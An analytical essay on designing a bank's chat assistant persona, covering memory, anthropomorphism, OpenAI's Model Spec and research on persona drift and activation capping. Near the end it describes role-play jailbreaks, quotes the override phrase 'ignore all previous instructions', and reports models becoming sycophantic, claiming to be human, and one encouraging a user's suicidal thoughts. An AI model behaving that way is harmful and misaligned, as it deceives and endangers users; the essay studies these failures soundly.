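A customer who picks Candid from a menu knows that there were alternatives and where to find them again. A customer whose assistant adapts by itself may know neither. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *AI Persona*, describe how such a system can work. It keeps a profile of each user, with fields for demographics, personality, usage patterns and preferences. As the conversation continues, a language model updates each field:

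new value = f(old value, latest exchange)

Here f is the language model that makes the update. The system then adds the profile to the prompt without users having to request the change. The usage patterns include how a person buys things, which a bank might want to know for its own purposes.

The autonomy argument, that the bank should respect the customer's decision, supports the menu but not this kind of adaptation. Here the system decides for the customer, perhaps using information that the customer doesn't know it has. Even when customers choose openly, they authorize only what they understood the choice to cover, so someone who asks for a warmer Maya hasn't agreed to a more persuasive one.

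Supporters of inference could reply that it gives people what they would have chosen and spares them a menu that many will never open. A good waiter notices that a couple want to be left alone without asking them. This defense is reasonable, but it depends on the system guessing correctly what each person wants. The experiments give little reason to expect correct guesses from personality traits. Those traits didn't predict preferences in Völkel and colleagues' study, and in Eder and colleagues' experiment, giving introverts an introverted model lowered their trust.

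A system could ignore traits and learn from users' reactions by repeating whatever earned high ratings. But Eder and colleagues' participants gave high ratings to a model that agreed with them. A company that optimized for such ratings could adapt the assistant's opinions while believing it was adjusting the tone. Desai said the link between similarity and trust "opens so much room for innovation as well as manipulation".

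A user's choices can also conflict with what the same product infers about them. OpenAI notes that a saved memory may override the personality a user has selected, for example if the memory records a preference for serious replies. Someone who picked Quirky could then get a serious assistant without knowing why. If the user asked ChatGPT to save that preference, two of their own choices conflict, but if ChatGPT saved it unprompted, an inference has overridden the user's choice.

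The bank could avoid this by asking. After a customer has sent several very short messages, Maya could offer to keep its replies short too, and change nothing unless the customer agrees. This would interrupt the customer once, and the bank would find out whether it had guessed right.

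## The case for starting afresh in each session

Offering to adjust Maya's manner assumes that the bank's assistant needs a character. Some critics would prefer that the bank drop Maya and give customers a plain tool. A separate argument, based on privacy, is that the assistant should start each conversation knowing nothing about the customer. An identity that lasts only one session would satisfy both, but the bank could also remove just the character or just the memory.

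Starting afresh is simple to set up. A functional name such as "Billing assistant" describes what the assistant does without suggesting a person. With memory switched off, the model receives no notes from earlier conversations. Some general assistants also offer temporary chats, which neither use memory nor add to it, so a user can leave memory on for other conversations.

### The assistant as a tool

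Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has opposed human-like machines for decades. In a 1993 column, he argued that people want to predict and control what a computer does, and that they should be able to repeat an action, recover easily from a mistake and alter the interface to suit their needs. He counted control panels and cruise control as successes but warned that interfaces that adapt by themselves may be unpredictable. By that standard, an assistant could let a customer choose shorter replies from a menu but shouldn't shorten them unasked.

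Shneiderman also thinks that human-like language hides who is responsible. *Why Do A.I. Chatbots Use 'I'?* (Hill, 2025) reports that he objected when ChatGPT replied, "My apologies, but I won't be able to help you with that request." He suggested saying instead that OpenAI had designed GPT-4 not to respond to such requests. At the bank, "I'm afraid I can't waive that fee" makes the refusal sound like Maya's decision. A customer who reads "The bank doesn't allow fee waivers in this chat" knows to dispute the refusal with the bank.

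In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from a later book, Shneiderman says designers often conclude that computers should be human-like because psychologists found that people respond socially to human-like ones. He objects that the psychologists hadn't checked whether a different design would work better. This objection goes further than renaming Maya, since a customer trying to identify a strange payment might do better with a searchable list of transactions than with any conversation.

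Banks have given machines human identities before. Skinner (2014) recounts that in 1974 the First National Bank of Atlanta worried its new cash machine would seem cold, so it named the machine "Tillie the All Time Teller" and put a smiling blonde woman's face on the front. Tillie didn't last, and in *Guest Post* (2014) Shneiderman listed it among characters that customers had rejected, along with Microsoft's talking paperclip, Clippy. He predicted that newer ones would disappear too.

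That history is weak evidence. The blog's host pointed out that Siri and United Airlines' "Ask Alex" were still running, and NatWest's Cora has since handled millions of queries. Tillie may also have disappeared because it had helped customers trust cash machines and was no longer needed. In *On AI Anthropomorphism*, a 2023 debate with Shneiderman, Michael Muller suggested that people reject chatbots for poor service rather than for saying "I". Muller's team had built a programming assistant with a personified interface, and he said nobody who used it mistook it for more than a "smart toaster".

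Amanda Askell of Anthropic raises a different objection. She told Hill that tools have no judgment or ethics, so an assistant designed as one might go along with a harmful plan. The bank could partly solve this with rules, such as one requiring a warning whenever a loan's repayments exceed a set share of the customer's income. Cash machines already refuse some withdrawals without having a character. But rules work only for requests the bank can foresee, so Askell's objection is more convincing for general assistants, which people ask about almost anything.

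### Inviting people to treat it as someone

*Mirages* (Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2023) argues against "gratuitous" human-like features in systems that converse with people. It cites research suggesting that people treat machines as human mostly by habit, without really believing they are. A customer might know that Maya is software and still feel rude for ending the chat abruptly. Human-like features produce this effect in combination, and *Mirages* compares them to the lines and patches of paint that together make a face in a portrait. First names, personas and professed preferences all contribute, and one danger is that people will trust the system's answers more than they should.

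A disclaimer may not be enough to prevent this. In an example from Abercrombie and colleagues, someone asks a chatbot about the feeling of sun on its skin. The chatbot replies that it has no body, but also says "I understand that many people enjoy" the sensation. Their rewritten version replaces "I" with "language models" and attributes the claim about people's enjoyment to "the data used to develop this model". This is clearer about what the system is, but few customers would enjoy a long conversation in that style.

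In *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) gave 350 Americans a selection from 700 exchanges with language models and asked them to make the replies less human-like. Two people judged each exchange, and at least one of them found signs of human-likeness in about 80% of the replies. The participants' edits, together with suggestions from earlier research, produced a list of 28 kinds of change. People removed "I", apologies, thanks and follow-up questions. One objected to a line because it "sounds like a customer service person".

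Some of the edits would make a bank's assistant worse. Participants removed direct advice and information that the user hadn't asked for, which at a bank could include a warning about a loan. They also removed expressions of uncertainty because doubt seemed human to them, but a customer needs to know when an answer is uncertain. Other edits didn't make the chatbot seem less human. One participant changed a chatbot's claim to have been a teenager from 2008 to 2012 into a claim to have been "a young AI" in those years, which still implied that it had a childhood. Cheng and colleagues collected these edits without testing how well they work, and they warn that some may backfire.

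A bank therefore has to choose which human-like features to remove. *HumT DumT* (2025) estimates how human-like a text's tone is by comparing how probable animate and inanimate pronouns would be for its speaker. The bank could use this score to measure progress, but a low score wouldn't show that it had removed the harmful features. Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at MIT, told Hill that the problem is performed empathy rather than the word "I". If Turkle is right, the bank could keep "I can't find that payment" and drop "I know how stressful this must be".

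### Female names and voices

*I'd Blush if I Could* (2019), UNESCO's report with the EQUALS partnership, criticized the identities that companies had given their voice assistants. Its title was Siri's old reply to users who called it a bitch, which Apple had changed by April 2019 to "I don't know how to respond to that". The report warned that obliging assistants with women's voices reinforce the idea that women should be obliging, even when people insult them. According to ITEdgeNews' *New recommendations to improve gender equality in digital professions*, UNESCO recommended that companies stop making assistants female by default, explore a neutral "machine gender" and announce at the start that the assistant isn't human.

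This can become an argument against giving assistants human identities in general. Calling the bank's assistant Maya gives a woman's name to software that looks up balances and apologizes for fees, which fits a stereotype of women in service roles. Renaming it Tom would avoid that stereotype, but the bank would still be deciding what sort of person should serve its customers, and adding a voice would raise similar questions about age and accent. The bank could avoid most of these questions by calling it "Billing assistant."

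UNESCO didn't go that far. Dezeen's *United Nations criticises voice assistants for promoting gender biases* reported that one of UNESCO's good examples was Kai, a chatbot from the banking-software company Kasisto that describes itself as a genderless robot. Kai has a name and a personality, so a bank can address UNESCO's complaint without giving up either. But a neutral design wouldn't always work. Abercrombie and colleagues note that people assigned a gender even to Q, a voice designed to sound genderless.

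### Memory and the impression of a person

The arguments so far concern character, and an assistant could satisfy all of them while remembering everything. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, sees no evidence that today's AI is conscious, but he fears that people will believe it is and campaign for its rights. His essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025) lists features that would make AI seem conscious, including both an empathetic personality and memory, as well as fluent language. He writes that an assistant that recalls earlier conversations gives a stronger sense of "another persistent entity in the conversation".

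Suleyman proposes that companies build in "discontinuities", moments that break the illusion and remind users of the system's limits. He doesn't propose forgetting users between sessions, though that would be an obvious example. He says that an AI with memory is far more useful than one without, and his essay's slogan is "Personality without personhood". Microsoft had added memory to its workplace Copilot a month earlier. Suleyman's argument therefore supports an assistant that remembers facts but doesn't act as though it were a person.

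*A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026) extends the criticism to Anthropic, whose constitution encourages Claude to have a clear sense of what it values and what kind of entity it is. Suleyman argues that Claude will then present itself as having a self because Anthropic trained it to. But if Anthropic is right that current training produces human-like behavior by default, labeling a model "Billing assistant" won't be enough to remove its character.

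### What the bank doesn't keep

The privacy argument applies however human the assistant seems. A customer asking how to close a joint account may mention a divorce. If the bank stores that as a memory, it could appear on a tablet the couple still share, or thieves could steal it. The bank could also use it to decide when to offer the customer a loan. None of this can happen if the bank keeps no record of the remark.

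A human-like character makes memory riskier. Cheng and colleagues cite research suggesting that expressions of empathy can make people more comfortable disclosing private information. Abercrombie and colleagues cite findings that people reciprocate when a system discloses something about itself, even if the disclosure is obviously insincere. A warm Maya with a good memory might therefore collect more information about its customers and retain it.

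But switching off memory only controls what the model receives. The bank will probably still keep transcripts to investigate fraud and complaints, and the company behind a temporary chat may also keep a copy for a while. Without memory, the assistant can't bring up the divorce next month or use it in a sales pitch, but anyone who steals the transcripts can still read about it. Deleting them would protect the customer better, but would also destroy the evidence of what the assistant had promised.

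Forgetting also does not prevent an assistant from influencing a user within a single conversation. If a customer says that debt frightens them, the assistant could use that fear to persuade them.

### Continuity without a character

The most obvious drawback of starting afresh is that customers have to repeat themselves, which is worst in long cases. A disputed payment can take weeks to settle and involve a form, a reply from the shop and a temporary refund. An assistant that knows only about today's conversation might ask for the form again, or tell the customer to wait for a refund that has already arrived. The customer also can't ask for the assistant that was helpful last time, because nothing identifies it.

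A case file would solve much of this. Hospitals and courts use files to pass work between people who may never meet, and the bank's software could do the same for its assistant. When the customer next signs in, the model would receive a short record of the dispute: the customer reported an £84 payment on March 3, the bank sent a form on March 4, and the shop has until March 18 to reply. "Billing assistant" could continue from there without a name, a backstory or any claim to have met the customer.

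The wording would matter because "I remember you telling me about this" suggests that someone has been thinking about the customer, while "Your case shows that you reported this on March 3" gives the same fact without suggesting that. Cheng and colleagues' participants likewise removed phrases implying that the system remembered a past.

A case file is also easier to limit than a general memory. It covers one problem, the customer can check each entry, and the bank can stop supplying it to the model once the problem is over. It need not record that the customer is chatty or dislikes bad news, so it shouldn't gradually change the assistant's manner. But it is still stored information, and the bank has to decide what belongs in it. The divorce might be irrelevant to a disputed restaurant bill but essential to a dispute over a joint account.

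Files work less well when nobody has opened a case. A customer who asks about overdraft charges every month for half a year may be in financial trouble, but each question looks routine on its own. An assistant with memory could notice the pattern and mention the bank's hardship team. The bank could instead look for such patterns in its account data, but it would still be building a profile of the customer. The problem is greater for general assistants. Someone who discusses a novel or an illness for a year has no single case, and a file that covered everything useful would be hard to distinguish from memory.

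A file also can't give customers the feeling that the same person is still looking after them. Maya could, but the feeling would be partly an illusion, because the model behind Maya may have changed since their last conversation. For a long or distressing case, the bank could put an employee's name and phone number in the file.

### Personas that users supply

Even if the bank gives its assistant no persona, customers may give it one. Hill's young daughters decided ChatGPT should have a name and suggested "Captain Poophead". ChatGPT proposed "Spark" instead, and the family adopted it. When one of the girls later asked Spark what its favorite food was, it answered pizza, which it called "perfect for sharing with friends".

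A persona can also persist without the user asking for it. In *ChatGPT Persona. Non-standard interactions*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a user described creating several characters with ChatGPT, including a rich socialite called Amber Summers. Four months later, after a change of model, new chats still had Amber's mannerisms. When the user asked ChatGPT who it was, it described Amber in detail. Another forum member suggested that the memory feature had stored an instruction to act like Amber, or that the user had put Amber in the custom instructions and forgotten about it. Nobody confirmed either explanation. If one of them is right, starting each chat without memory or custom instructions would have removed Amber.

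Starting afresh might not have removed Artis, a loving persona that another user in the same discussion had created. The user deleted the saved memories and custom instructions, opened a new chat and felt that Artis still recognized them. ChatGPT said it was responding to the user's phrasing and expectations. A model's account of its own workings is poor evidence, and some stored information may have survived the deletion. But the explanation is plausible, because greeting an assistant as a lost love prompts it to respond as one.

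The bank can't stop a customer from calling "Billing assistant" Bill, but it can decide how the assistant responds. The simplest policy would be to let it answer to the name without inventing a personal history.

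## The case for fixed values with an adjustable name and manner

The compromise view keeps an assistant's values fixed and lets its name and manner vary. At a bank, for example, every customer gets the same honesty, the same safety limits (the things the assistant won't help with) and the same true answer when they ask whether they are talking to a person. The bank can choose the assistant's name, tone and style, and customers can then change them. A customer can call the assistant Bill, but the bank won't let it claim to have had a childhood.

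Fixing the assistant's values while letting users adjust its name and manner combines the more convincing parts of two rival arguments. The case for equal treatment was stronger for values than for manner, and the case for autonomy was strongest on matters of taste. The bank does lose some consistency, since a woman can no longer tell her father how the assistant will sound, though she can still tell him that it never guesses at a balance.

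The compromise also depends on being able to separate values from manner and to change the manner without changing the values.

### OpenAI's order of authority

OpenAI tries to draw that line in its Model Spec, a public document on how it wants its models to behave. It published the first version in May 2024 and the latest on October 29, 2026. The Spec covers ChatGPT and the models that other companies build on, so it would apply to Maya if the bank used an OpenAI model.

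The Spec ranks instructions by who gives them, in what OpenAI calls the chain of command. The October 2025 text (OpenAI, 2025) has five levels. Root rules come only from the Spec, and nobody can override them. Most are prohibitions, such as those on contributing to catastrophic risks or physical harm. System rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by a user's age. The developer's instructions (here, the bank's) rank third, followed by the user's (the customer's). Guidelines rank last and are defaults that are easily overridden. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the latest version.

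If the bank tells Maya to discuss only banking and a customer asks for a poem about a cat, the bank's instruction takes precedence. If the customer asks for blunt replies and later for gentle ones, the later request takes precedence because both have the same rank. Typing "ignore all previous instructions" should have no effect, since a lower-ranking message may not change how the model interprets a higher-ranking rule.

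### Which defaults give way

Most of OpenAI's Model Spec consists of defaults, and some are much easier to change than others. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) explains that an implied request can change tone and style. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate. The request implies that some swearing is welcome, so the guideline against it no longer applies.

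Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults too, but only an explicit instruction can change them. OpenAI argues that they shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes", and that a user who wants a different factual stance should have to ask for it, so that the change is visible. An assistant may therefore answer a customer's slang with slang, but it shouldn't say a loan is affordable just because the customer is plainly hoping to hear that.

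The October 2026 revision kept this distinction. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but it shouldn't infer that preference from what it thinks they want to hear. The revision also removed most of the detailed guidance on style, which now follows people's preferences. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) had described a default style, "warm, empathetic, and helpful", that users could adapt.

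The Spec is looser than the compromise in that an explicit instruction can override truthfulness. This can be useful, as when a customer who wants to practice spotting scams asks the assistant to play a fraudster. But the instruction can also come from the bank, and OpenAI notes that users may not know what a developer has told the model. Requiring an explicit instruction was meant to make the change visible, but in this case the customer can't see the instruction.

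OpenAI says that customization and personalization in its own product, ChatGPT, should never override anything above the guideline level. It encourages other companies to follow the same principle but doesn't require it, though its usage policies still apply to them. It also gives developers broad latitude, on the theory that those who restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. That theory is less convincing for a bank, whose customers are unlikely to move their accounts because its chat assistant is too restrictive.

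### Playing a character and admitting to being an AI

The chain of command allows many personas. The bank can choose the assistant's name and manner, and a customer can ask it to talk like a pirate. OpenAI says that a user who asks for a roast should generally get one, despite a low-ranking default against abuse. Higher-ranking rules still apply when a model plays a character, so the pirate may swear but may not help anyone build a bomb. However, adopting a role can make some models more likely to give harmful answers.

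If the model has to be truthful by default, it also has to be truthful about what it is. In a game that the customer started, the model can play a pirate who claims to be human without deceiving the customer. But when the bank's system prompt says that Maya is 34 and comes from Leeds, the customer hasn't agreed to a game and can be deceived. Under the compromise, Maya has to drop that story and say it is an AI as soon as a customer sincerely asks whether it is a person, which the law in some places also requires.

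A bank that wants this to hold for everyone should write the admission into Maya's system prompt and keep it out of the settings customers can change, rather than rely on the model's defaults.

### What the assistant infers

Memory makes the line harder to keep, as the stored preference for "minimal hedging" showed. OpenAI's October 2026 revision has a new section on memory and other context, which KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes in detail. Under it, the model should keep what a user said separate from what it has concluded about them, and shouldn't turn a one-time request into a standing preference unless the user says so. A customer who once wrote "just give me the number" may still want to hear about the assistant's doubts next month.

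Preferences that the model infers should never override explicit instructions of the same or higher rank. If choosing from a menu counts as an explicit instruction, then ChatGPT's guess that someone likes serious replies shouldn't override that person's choice of the Quirky personality.

KIberblick mentions another principle, that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalization. That would be a good test of the compromise at the bank, and Gus would pass it if the customer would have learned nothing more from Maya.

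A written rule doesn't guarantee the behavior. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. OpenAI had explained in March that such gaps arise because training can lag behind changes to the text, can accidentally teach something that contradicts it, and can never cover every situation. *SpecEval* (2025), which examines how well models follow their developers' published specifications, points to an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic even though the Spec prohibited this. The Spec does at least give outsiders a standard to test the models against, and OpenAI has released test scenarios for that purpose.

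### Who sets the bounds

In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk and colleagues (2023) proposed limits on how far a model should adapt to one person, more than a year before the first Model Spec. They expected personalized models to need only small technical advances, and they wanted policy to be ready in time. They classified the benefits and risks of personalization and proposed a governance framework with three tiers of restrictions and requirements.

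At a bank, the tiers might be the law, the bank's own policy and the customer's settings, each limited by the one above. The law might require the bank to state the full cost of a loan. The bank's policy might forbid its assistant from recommending a particular investment. The customer could then decide whether Gus explains the loan's cost in one sentence or five.

One weakness of relying on the Spec alone is that OpenAI writes the rules and can change them. A tier for the law would address this. Constantin notes that OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the new balance, but neither a customer nor the bank has a vote on it.

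Kirk and colleagues also discussed the difficulty of enforcing their framework and left open how a product as large as ChatGPT would learn from each user's feedback. The method would affect enforcement, because a regulator can read a customer's preferences if the bank stores them as a note that it adds to the prompt. The regulator would have to test how each version of the model behaves if the bank trains a separate one for each customer.

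### Who may change each part

For the bank, the compromise leads to roughly this division:

| Part of the persona | Who may change it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The customer, starting from the bank's default | A new name needn't alter any answers, but the bank should refuse misleading ones, such as a real employee's name. |
| Voice | The customer, from a range the bank offers | Some voices are easier for a customer to follow, and the bank can check each one for clarity. |
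| Length, formality and emoji | The customer, or the assistant with the customer's agreement | People's needs differ, and a short reply can still include a warning. |
| Warmth and humor | The customer, within limits the bank has tested | These may affect accuracy. |
| Stated background | The bank, if the story is obviously fictional | Customers could mistake "ten years in mortgages" for a qualification. |
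| Stored facts about the customer | The customer, by correcting or deleting them | The facts may be wrong, private or out of date. |
| Accuracy, doubts and warnings | The bank may add to them, but nobody may weaken them | Customers considering the same loan need the same information. |
| Admission of being an AI | Nobody | Customers can't agree to a deception they don't know about. |
| Safety limits | The model's developer sets them, and the bank may tighten them | A harmful answer can hurt people outside the conversation. |

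Some traits don't fit neatly into any row. Earlier versions of the Spec had whole sections instructing the model to love humanity and be curious, and these traits ranked equally with truthfulness. The October 2026 revision cut most of this material when it retired the style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that these traits were never matters of style and would have ranked them higher instead.

The bank would face the same disagreement over patience. Suppose a customer sets the assistant to be blunt and then doesn't understand an overdraft fee after two explanations. If patience is part of manner, the customer has turned it off and may get a curt third answer. If it is a value, the assistant should explain the fee again, but bluntly. One way to decide is to ask whether a customer could fairly complain if others received the trait and they didn't. Few people would complain about receiving fewer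 emoji, but someone who paid a fee because the assistant stopped explaining it would.

Flattery is another trait that is hard to classify as either manner or values. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records that on the day of the new Spec, OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans but left the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans unchanged. If flattery is only manner, this is an ordinary difference between products. But if it affects what people learn about their own ideas, the change may have affected the substance of the answers on some plans and not others.

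### Whether warmth can change by itself

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested something very close to the compromise's main assumption in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. Their instructions for making replies warmer required preserving "all factual details, technical accuracy, and core content". The rewritten replies couldn't be much longer than the originals or use emoji, and code and quotations had to stay unchanged.

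The instructions were to convey warmth by empathizing with the user's particular situation, offering reassurance and comfort, and validating the user's feelings. Further instructions were to create closeness through informal language, an inclusive "we" and the tone of someone talking to a trusted friend. A bank that wanted a friendlier Maya might write much the same instructions.

Training models to be warm made them less reliable and more sycophantic, even though the instructions asked for the same facts in a kinder voice. This is a serious problem for the compromise of fixing an assistant's values while adjusting its manner. A company that trains its assistant to sound warmer can't assume it will stay as accurate, even if the company has told its writers not to change the facts.

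One possible explanation is that a model doesn't learn manner separately from everything else. Marks and colleagues describe post-training as selecting a character from the many a model can already produce. In the texts models learn from, people who comfort others probably soften bad news fairly often. Training on warm replies might then favor a character who softens bad news, even if none of those replies did.

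The instructions suggest another explanation, since validating a feeling can come close to endorsing the belief behind it. Suppose a customer writes, "I'm so relieved that my overdraft is free until June." A warm reply would naturally begin by sharing the relief. If the overdraft isn't free, the model then has to correct the customer, and a model that has learned to be comforting may leave out the correction.

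If the second explanation is right, only particular kinds of warmth are dangerous. The bank could keep the informal language and the "we" but drop the validation. It could also worry less about settings such as sentence length or the choice between *tu* and *vous*, which involve no reassurance.

### Tone set by a prompt or a menu

Most banks would make Maya friendlier by adding a line to the system prompt or letting customers pick a friendly style from a menu, rather than by retraining the model. The menu probably also works by changing the model's instructions. A result about training may not apply to these methods. A prompt leaves the model unchanged, and it can pair the request for warmth with a rule, such as "correct a customer's mistake before offering any comfort".

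There are also reasons to expect some of the same trouble. A prompt asking for warmth draws on the same associations between kindness and agreement that the model learned from its training texts. OpenAI's sample replies about the raccoon suggest that a menu setting can affect content too. If the developer made the underlying model less accurate by training it to be warm, choosing Efficient may shorten its replies without making them more accurate.

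The bank can measure this for its own assistant by putting the same questions, with known answers, to a plain Maya and a warm one, and counting wrong answers and missing warnings. Some of the simulated customers should be upset, and some should state a mistaken belief. Suppose the plain version gets 30 of 1,000 questions wrong and the warm version gets 45 wrong, an increase of only 1.5 percentage points. If all 15 extra errors come from the 200 questions in which the customer was mistaken, the error rate for those questions has risen by 7.5 points, much more than the overall average suggests.

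A menu of styles and settings multiplies the number of versions of the assistant that the bank would have to test. ChatGPT's seven styles, combined with four settings that could each be low, normal or high, would give 7 × 3⁴ = 567 versions. The bank could automate the tests, but offering customers fewer choices would be simpler.

The bank could also have its software insert the most important sentences, such as the loan warning, word for word, and let the model write only the text around them. Maya and Gus would then give identical warnings whatever their manner. The bank would still have to check the surrounding text, because a warm Maya might follow the warning with "but I'm sure you'll be fine".

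## Whether a persona holds over time and under pressure

Studies of persona drift suggest that assistants often don't stay close to the way they were set up, and all four views depend on their doing so. A bank could test a warm Maya on a thousand separate questions and still not know how it would behave an hour into a difficult chat, or with a customer determined to make it misbehave.

A model can drift in two directions. If the bank has told it to be Maya, it can slide back toward the default character its developer trained, losing Maya's manner and perhaps no longer following some of the bank's rules. It can also drift away from the default character, so that even a plain "Billing assistant" begins to talk like someone else. This second kind of drift is more dangerous, because a model's safe behavior seems to depend partly on its default character.

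### How an assigned persona fades

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of whether models keep following their system prompts during a conversation. The researchers had two copies of a model talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply only in French or to be joyful about everything. At each round, they put a test question to one copy and used a short program to check whether its answer followed its prompt. Across 200 conversations, Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its prompt less and less over eight rounds. It also began to follow the other copy's instructions, which it could only pick up from the conversation. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 drifted from its prompt too.

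Li and colleagues suspected that the cause was attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text when it produces the next word. In a smaller model from the same family, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped after each new message from the other speaker. They tried raising that share with a formula:

new share = (old share)^k

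Here k is between 0 and 1, and a lower k gives a bigger boost. With k at 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The boost reduced drift, which fits the attention explanation but doesn't prove it. Stronger boosts also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages also reduced drift, but left less room for other text in the model's input. A bank that buys its model from another company could use repetition, since repetition doesn't require access to the model's internal calculations.

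Both models are now obsolete, but *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites later studies that found the same problem in other models. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues had seven newer models play eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. That is longer than 99.99% of the conversations in a large collection of real chats. The characters faded gradually, and they faded faster when the user wanted ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe, than when the user interviewed them about themselves. The conversations were well within the models' length limits, so the models were still receiving the character's description.

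This is a problem for the bank, whose customers will ask Maya for help with payments, not about its favorite author. But the way the characters faded is somewhat reassuring. On personality tests, the models' answers moved closer to those the same models gave with no assigned character. Because the characters were at first more likely than the plain models to comply with harmful requests, fading made them refuse more of those requests and narrowed the gap.

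### Measuring distance from the default

*The Assistant Axis*, published in January 2026, describes a way to measure how far a model has moved from its default character. The researchers studied Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, three open models whose internal calculations anyone can inspect. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers looked for a pattern in those numbers that would show which character the model was playing.

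The researchers started with 275 roles, such as editor, consultant, jester and ghost. For each role, the model answered the same 240 questions under five different system prompts, producing 1,200 answers. The researchers had another model check the answers and discarded those that didn't take on the role. They then averaged the activations across the remaining answers to get a vector for each role, a list of numbers that gives the role a position relative to the others.

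Next, they looked for the main way in which the roles differed. In all three models, fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The model's ordinary answers, without a role, were very close to the consultants' end. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between two averages:

axis = average for the default assistant − average for the roles

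A reply's position along this axis indicates how much the model is behaving like its default assistant. To check that the axis also affects behavior, the researchers pushed models along it by altering their activations. When they told Qwen to be a debugger and asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. After a push away from the default, it gave a human name and claimed more than a decade of experience. If a bank's assistant did this, it would deceive customers in the same way as a Maya that claimed ten years in mortgages, even though nobody had written the claim into its prompt.

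### Which conversations cause drift

The researchers then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with other AI models playing the users. The three models stayed near their defaults while helping with code or writing. They moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI.

The models stayed in character when users asked for a checklist or a technical explanation, but moved away from it when users revealed emotional distress, pressed them about their own nature or asked for a particular literary voice. The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. A model's position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before.

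If so, the subject of a chat may matter more to the bank than its length. Questions about balances should keep Maya near the default, but a customer who is frightened about debt may pull Maya away from it when a steady answer matters most. A change of subject can also bring a model back toward its default. In one conversation, Qwen was playing a criminal and complying with unethical requests. After several ordinary how-to questions, it returned to its normal range, and it refused the next harmful request in about half of the repeated trials.

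*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) also found that strong emotion from users can disrupt the default character. Two small models sometimes began replying in a bizarre, theatrical way, Gemma immediately and Llama over several turns. The study also suggests that assigned personas build on the default assistant. The personas it tested, which included a teacher and a dog, kept many of the internal features associated with the default assistant and added their own, while characters in stories that the models wrote did not keep these features. Maya may therefore modify the default assistant rather than replace it.

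Some models drift partly out of character during a long coding session. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) took a real programming session of 1,242 turns, copied the conversation at 12 points, and asked 23 models unrelated questions as if each had been in that session. When asked about its favorite programming language, a model might say in a fresh chat that it has no preferences, but name Python and praise it after the session. A judge model scored how closely each answer kept to the usual assistant manner, from 0 to 3. For 17 of the 23 models, the score was at least 0.30 lower after the session than after meaningless text of the same length.

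A liking for Python is much less worrying than a false claim to be human, and the models still identified themselves correctly when asked. The size of the shift is uncertain. When Ding and colleagues extended the study to 57 sessions, ratings from five judge models differed even on whether the average shift was toward or away from the assistant manner. The shift also varied widely between the tested models. In tests from September 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 hardly at all.

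The shift appeared early in the sessions and didn't grow steadily. It persisted after compaction, in which software replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary, but one short reminder of the intended manner largely reversed it. A bank could easily add such a reminder. It may work as a general reset, though, since a reminder with no persona in it restored the required answer format equally well.

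### From drift to harmful answers

*The Assistant Axis* tested whether distance from the default matters for safety. It assigned a model a role and asked it a harmless question, then followed with a harmful request, combining 2,750 openings with 440 such requests. The further the model's first reply was from the default, the more often its second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

Those are moderate correlations. Squaring them shows that distance from the default accounts for roughly 15–27% of the variation in harmful answers, so the particular character also matters. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the default, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Models that stayed close to the default very rarely gave harmful answers, though moving away from it did not always lead to them.

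Some people exploit this deliberately. In a role-play attack, a user asks a model to play a character who would comply with a request it should refuse. Such attacks usually worked on the three models, which rarely gave harmful answers to the same requests without a role. This is a reason for the bank to offer customers a menu of styles rather than an empty box for describing Gus, since a customer could use the box to describe a character who ignores the rules.

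Harm can also arise when nobody intends it. In one simulated conversation, Llama was cautious at first with a user in distress. The user grew attached to it, and the model slowly moved away from its default persona and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

### Activation capping

The same researchers tried to prevent this with activation capping, which stops a model's activations from moving too far from the default. At each of the chosen layers, the software applies this rule:

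new h = h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the layer's activations, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along the axis, and τ is the lowest position the researchers allow. Suppose τ is 10. If the position is 12, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If the position is 7, the smaller of −3 and 0 is −3, so the rule adds 3 × v, which brings the position back to 10 and changes nothing else about the activations.

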